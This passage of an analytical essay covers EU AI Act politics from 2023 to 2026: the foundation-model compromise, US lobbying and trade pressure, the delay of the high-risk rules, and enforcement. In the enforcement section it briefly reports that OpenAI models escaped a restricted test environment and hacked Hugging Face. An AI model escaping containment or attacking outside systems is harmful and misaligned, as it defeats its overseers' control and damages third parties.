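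The adopted Act makes some allowances for small companies. They get free, priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under an authority's supervision. They can use a simplified form for technical documentation and pay lower fees for outside assessments, and the smallest can run a simpler quality management system. They must still meet the substantive requirements, so a two-person company with a CV sorter must test it for bias, as a large one must.

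### The December compromise

By October 2023 the negotiators for the Council and the Parliament were moving towards a tiered system, with heavier duties for the most powerful models. The talks broke down on 9 November. At a Council working group meeting, France, Germany and Italy turned against any binding rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*.

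In a joint paper, the three governments then called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and insisted that the Act should regulate the application of AI and "not the technology as such", Rinke reported for Reuters in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*. Under their proposal, there would be no sanctions at first. The governments feared that an earlier idea, to bind only the major, mainly American providers, would reduce trust in smaller European ones, The Decoder reported.

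Members of the Parliament reacted angrily, and one told Politico that the move was "a declaration of war", according to GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* (2023). Brando Benifei, the Italian Social Democrat who led the negotiations alongside Tudorache, was more measured. *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*, by Mangin, reports that he said on 15 November that leaving the matter to later implementing rules might break the deadlock, but that "delegating is not the desired scenario". Both were responding to European governments rather than to the US government.

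The negotiators settled the question in the first 22 hours of the final talks, which began on 6 December. The table compares the Parliament's text with the Act as adopted.

| Subject | Parliament, June 2023 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and information for companies building on the model | All foundation models | All general-purpose models, except open-source ones without systemic risk |
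| Training data | Summary of copyrighted data, for generative AI | Summary of all training content, and a policy for respecting copyright |
| Finding and reducing risks | All foundation models | Only models with "systemic risk" |
| Safeguards against illegal content | Generative AI | No separate duty |
| Adversarial testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | Partly covered by general duties on testing and security | Explicit duties for models with systemic risk |

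The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. For a language model, engineers estimate this number as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Training on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with 70 billion parameters, which is below the threshold, and 3.6 × 10^25 for one with 400 billion, which is above it. A provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. The amount of computation is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can calculate it before training starts, which partly answers the complaint about vague terms.

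Contemporary accounts differ on who won. Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed" because binding duties survived. Huang, a reporter for The Information, wrote that the EU had loosened the rules after countries like France, Germany and Italy pushed back on behalf of Aleph Alpha and its French counterpart, Mistral AI. Both accounts are partly right, since the three governments failed to replace the law with codes of conduct, but most developers avoided the duty to find and reduce risks.

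France, Germany and Italy had no need to borrow their central argument from Washington. The Commission's original proposal had rested on the same idea, and industry had been repeating it since 2022. American influence is still possible, because the argument was very close to the State Department's and the three governments made it only weeks after the department had circulated its comments. They also had votes in the Council, where they represented nearly half the EU's population and needed only one more government to block a decision.

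Several authors mainly credit or blame the start-ups. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, traces the negotiations from 2022. It finds that EU legislators resisted the large multinationals until June 2023 and gave way once Mistral and Aleph Alpha had won over their own governments, which trusted them more than the multinationals and worried about European competitiveness. The timing alone cannot prove this, because the State Department's comments arrived in the same months. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), the campaign group that had criticised the non-paper, blames the start-ups and Big Tech together. Its *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) reports that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year were with industry. That figure is evidence of access, but it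 does little to show which companies changed the text.

The content of the deal is better evidence. The State Department had wanted the EU to regulate use, but the EU kept rules for the development of every general-purpose model. The start-ups wanted relief for themselves and largely got it. In December 2023 the Commission expected OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, both American, to cross the threshold. By September 2026, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Nagrath cites, 12 developers had probably crossed it, seven of them American and one European.

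## US pressure on the AI Act in 2025 and 2026

The two sides still cooperated in 2024, when the AI Office and the new US AI Safety Institute agreed to set up a dialogue and both the EU and the United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, three weeks after President Trump returned to office, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Fortune quotes him as saying it would be a "terrible mistake" for European countries to go on "tightening the screws on U.S. tech companies". He singled out the EU's data protection law and its Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms deal with illegal content and other risks. The speech was plainly about the AI Act as well, since he was arguing against heavy AI regulation in Paris six months before the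 Act's rules on models took effect. Vance was open to international rules, but wanted ones that "foster the creation of AI technology, rather than strangle it", as quoted in Heather (2025), in *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*.

### The démarche of April 2025

Two months later the US government put its objections in a formal démarche to the Commission. It asked the EU to pause the implementation of the AI Act. If the EU would not do that, it should at least repair the code of practice, the voluntary document that tells providers of general-purpose models how they can comply. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How the US government wants to rewrite EU’s code of practice*, drew on a detailed commentary from the US administration and listed the changes it wanted:

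- more flexibility for companies, and less prescriptive commitments;
- closer alignment with the text of the Act;
- stronger protection of trade secrets;
- a clearer account of how the code relates to EU copyright law.

The US Mission to the EU also wrote to several member governments. According to PYMNTS's *Trump Administration Pushes EU to Delay AI Regulations* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg report, the Mission wanted the pause to last until the EU had dealt with US objections, and it offered to send technical experts to explain them. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed that the letter had arrived.

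The Commission could not have granted the pause on its own. The dates are in the Act, so the Parliament and the Council would have had to amend it, which may be why the letter also went to national capitals. The code was easier to change because the independent experts drafting it under the AI Office's supervision could revise it without legislation. They had published a third draft in March.

The commentary is not public, so outsiders do not know which clauses of the draft it criticised. The best indication comes from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which praised the letter and said it echoed many of the Chamber's own concerns. Sean Heather, a senior vice president there, complained that the draft required companies to disclose the architecture and size of their models and to accept testing by "undefined third parties". He doubted that the AI Office could keep such information secure. Google's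 parent company, Alphabet, had also criticised the provisions on independent testing.

The objection to outside testing had some merit. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them and try to provoke dangerous behaviour, but does not require them to use outside testers. The complaint about architecture was weaker, because the Act itself requires providers to document a model's architecture and number of parameters, and no code could have removed that duty.

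Companies could decline to sign the code and show compliance in another way. Heather still expected it to become the benchmark in practice, and he was probably right, since a company that did not sign would have no agreed template for persuading the AI Office that it complied.

Much of this repeated earlier American comments. In a 2022 non-paper, the US had asked for protection of trade secrets, and in 2023 the State Department had complained about vague terms and the cost of compliance. But in both years US officials had proposed edits to a draft they expected to become law. In 2025 they asked the EU to stop applying a law that the Parliament had passed by 523 votes to 46, and to resume only once the US government was satisfied. That would have given Washington more influence than the voice at the AI Board it had requested in 2022.

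The US government also had less to offer as an alternative to the Act, since Trump had revoked President Biden's order on reporting safety tests.

### The negotiators' warning and the final code

Current and former MEPs who had helped negotiate the Act also criticised the third draft, from the other side of the debate. They wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, on 25 March 2025, about a month before the press reported the démarche. Brando Benifei was the first signatory.

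The MEPs objected to the third draft of the code because it moved risks to democracy and fundamental rights to a list that providers "may choose to assess". The first draft had treated large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk, the second had referred more generally to large-scale manipulation that threatens democratic values, and both had included large-scale discrimination. The MEPs called the third draft's reinterpretation of the law "dangerous, undemocratic" and said it created legal uncertainty. They warned that providers with extreme political positions could use their models to distort European elections.

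The Act's wording supported the MEPs, because its definition of systemic risk covers foreseeable harm to fundamental rights and to "the society as a whole". But the definition is narrower than they suggested in their letter, since the risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination by a CV sorter, for example, is not a systemic risk simply because the sorter runs on a large model.

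Benifei suspected that American pressure had influenced the changes, though he offered no direct evidence and the companies were also lobbying hard then. He thought it "very naive" to expect concessions to please the Trump administration, "because it would never be enough".

Washington considered the draft too strict, while the people who had negotiated the AI Act considered it too weak. Both could be right, since Washington was mostly concerned with how providers test and what they disclose, and the negotiators with which risks providers test for.

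The final code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, was a compromise. It kept four risks that every provider of a model with systemic risk must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and society, and assess any they identify. This goes further than the third draft but leaves much to the provider's judgement, so it falls short of the firm duty the MEPs had wanted.

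The code also kept the requirement for outside evaluation, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for providers that cannot find a qualified evaluator. It kept the copyright chapter too, but dropped a draft measure on checking datasets that a developer had obtained from others.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code of practice. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, whose head of global affairs had called the draft "unworkable and infeasible", refused to sign. Five of the largest American developers evidently found the final code acceptable, which makes it hard to argue that it was unworkable.

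### The House hearing of May 2025

On 21 May 2025, a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing on AI regulation. The EU AI Act was a main subject, but the argument was partly about American law. The next day, House Republicans passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, though the Senate later removed the moratorium.

The critics treated the Act as a warning. *European Union AI regulation is both model and warning for U.S. lawmakers* (Gross, 2025) reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the subcommittee that American developers might be squeezed between a "Brussels Effect" of European rules and a "Sacramento Effect" of state ones. Heather said that Colorado and other states were already copying the EU. He noted that American organisations had produced 40 notable models in 2024, compared with 15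 from Chinese organisations and three from European ones.

Some of Heather's testimony was out of date. He objected to applying high-risk requirements to all general-purpose AI, an approach closer to France's 2022 proposal than to the law as adopted. He also argued both that small companies would struggle to comply and that lighter duties for them might be a way to favour European firms over American ones.

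Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said the United States did not have to choose between regulating AI and having successful start-ups, calling this "a false choice". She argued that America's lead owed much to investment in science, immigration policies that welcome founders, lenient bankruptcy laws and tolerance for risk, so it was "false and disingenuous" to blame European regulation for Europe having few large technology firms. She also said Congress could learn from how the EU protects consumers.

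Trahan made the stronger argument about the AI Act, because the duties for model providers had not yet begun and could hardly explain why Europe produced three models in 2024. Two law professors whom Gross interviewed made similar points. Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley put more weight on Europe's labour market and lack of finance, and said that the law had not "had the chance to have teeth yet". Peter Salib of the University of Houston thought the Act played some part, but only as part of a longer European tradition of strict digital rules that does seem to reduce innovation. Critics can still reply that investors respond to laws before they apply, though neither side at the hearing had a good measure of that effect.

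### Which laws Washington tied to trade

Trump had called EU regulation "a form of taxation" at Davos in January 2025, and in April he announced a 20% tariff on European goods, then suspended most of it for talks. The démarche therefore reached Brussels during a trade negotiation, though neither press account of it mentions a tariff threat.

The talks ended in a joint statement on 21 August 2025, which set a 15% US tariff on most EU exports. In it, the two sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not introduce fees for heavy users of telecoms networks. The statement does not mention the AI Act, the Digital Services Act (DSA) or the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts how the largest platforms treat rivals and business users. The Commission maintained that its digital rules had never been up for negotiation. On 25 August, Trump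 threatened new tariffs over those rules.

It is easy to lump these disputes together, and they concern quite different laws.

| Date | Who | Rules at issue | Demand or threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | US Mission to the EU | AI Act and code of practice | A pause; no reported threat of tariffs |
| August 2025 | President Trump | Digital taxes, and rules on digital services and markets | Tariffs and limits on chip exports |
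| July 2026 | A group of US lawmakers | DSA and DMA | A Section 301 investigation |
| August 2026 | US government | Environmental and human rights rules for companies | Unspecified action |
| October 2026 | US ambassador to the EU | A plan to reserve satellite spectrum for European firms | "Devastating" retaliation |

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the US Trade Representative to investigate unfair foreign practices and respond with tariffs. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, US lawmakers who wanted such an investigation argued that the DSA and the DMA fall disproportionately on Apple, Google, Meta and Amazon, a charge the Commission rejects.

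The AI Act probably attracted fewer threats because it had cost American companies less. The Commission fined Apple and Meta a combined €700 million under the DMA in April 2025, but it could not fine model providers under the AI Act until August 2026. The distinction between the laws is also starting to matter less for AI companies, because the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA, and a trade dispute over that law could now involve OpenAI.

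The August 2026 dispute over the EU's green reporting rules gives some support to Benifei's prediction. Wälde (2026), in *US threatens EU over its green reporting rules*, reports that Washington accused the EU of not keeping its promises under the trade deal. According to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026), the EU had already narrowed the rules under pressure from businesses, but the US said this did not go far enough.

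### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

The US government asked for a pause in April 2025. In November, the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk AI systems, and the delay became law in 2026. The timing could suggest that US pressure worked.

The official reason was that standards, guidance and many national authorities were late, which was true and easy to check. A maker of CV-sorting software would have had to prove that its data and testing were good enough without the standards intended for that purpose.

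Like the Americans, some European companies and politicians wanted a delay. In July 2025 more than 40 companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the duties for both high-risk systems and models. Regnier replied that there would be no pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, called for a delay to the high-risk rules.

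There is some evidence of American involvement. In November 2025 the Financial Times quoted a senior EU official as saying that Brussels had been discussing changes to the AI Act with the Trump administration. Earlier that year, Virkkunen had denied that US pressure was softening EU rules and attributed the changes to a wish for innovation and investment, according to Nover's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*. Her denial came before the postponement, and it is weak evidence in any case, because a commissioner would be unlikely to admit giving way.

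The US démarche had concentrated on the code for general-purpose models, the part of the law that falls most directly on OpenAI, Google and their rivals. Those duties began on schedule in August 2025, as did the Commission's power to fine a year later. The EU instead delayed the rules for makers of hiring software, medical devices and machinery, many of them European. The 2026 amendments also widened the AI Office's powers, a change no American official is known to have requested.

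American pressure may have made some governments more willing to accept a delay. It may also have made a delay harder to defend, because members of the Parliament did not want to appear to obey Trump. Late standards and European worries about competitiveness are enough to explain the decision without American pressure. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times also attributed the Act's slow implementation to fears about competitiveness, along with shortages of staff and money.

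### Enforcement in Brussels, a voluntary pact in Washington

The Commission first used its new powers over model providers in late August 2026, a few weeks after several AI laboratories disclosed security incidents. In one, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Virkkunen said the requests for information covered how developers prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that does not answer can receive a second request, and then a fine.

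In September Regnier told providers to "get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes his reminder that the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. But the Commission had limited ability to act on this threat. The AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people, and it was unclear whether the Act covered the Hugging Face attack, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Axel Voss, a German conservative MEP and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, thought enforcement was too weak.

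Meanwhile, the US government was building its own, softer controls. It had developed a voluntary framework that let officials examine some advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the government had reviewed the company's Astra model. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

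The companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to check that the controls work, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump praised their "self-policing" and that the text left open turning the steps into law later. Google had objected to independent testing in Brussels but was now accepting outside scrutiny in Washington, although an auditor who checks a company's controls does less than an evaluator who tests its model.

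Four weeks before the accord, Virkkunen argued at a G20 innovation summit in North Carolina that the two sides were closer than they looked. She said American safeguards often come "via court cases" but address "very similar concerns". Earlier speakers had been less conciliatory. Musk said that things in the EU are "generally default illegal", according to Axios' *EU tech chief*. Musk's remark, like Obernolte's "permission slip", describes the AI Act poorly.

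Virkkunen was right about the concerns, since both governments wanted to examine powerful models before release and have someone outside the company check its work. A company that refuses risks a fine in Europe, whereas the American accord is, in Trump's words, "morally binding".

Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, agrees that the policies are converging, but finds that distrust now prevents officials from saying so in public. He traces the worst of this distrust to Trump's attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026, which was unrelated to technology.

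In October, as part of this wider dispute, US ambassador Andrew Puzder told Henry Foy of the Financial Times that European companies "should be wary" of retaliation if the EU kept American firms out of parts of its market. The immediate cause was the plan to reserve satellite spectrum, which would affect Musk's SpaceX (Meduza, *US threatens Europe with ‘devastating’ retaliation if EU restricts SpaceX’s access*, 2026).

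A Russian translation of the interview, Foy's *США готовят сокрушительное возмездие* (2026), adds that Puzder questioned whether the EU enforces the DMA to promote competition or to raise money. It also mentions a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would set sovereignty requirements for sensitive cloud services and is separate from the AI Act. On AI, Puzder wanted Europe to drop its regulatory mindset and join the United States in competing with China.

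### The renewed push for global rules

By November 2026 the EU was trying to bring the US into an international agreement on AI. It had already backed an initiative by Finland and Norway for a body to monitor AI safety. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, the EU hoped that a weaker Trump and voters' anger at technology companies would make a global pact more likely, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Von der Leyen saw an opportunity to discuss the subject with Congress, though she expected it to take time. Virkkunen was pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

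In 2026, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump's administration instead wanted to expand Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, into a wider agreement on economic security. EU countries objected to vague definitions and feared it would limit their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

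A friendlier Congress can hold hearings and pass bills, but the president can veto those bills, and his administration negotiates for the United States abroad. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reports that EU leaders plan to discuss AI again in February 2027. The new Congress takes office a month earlier.
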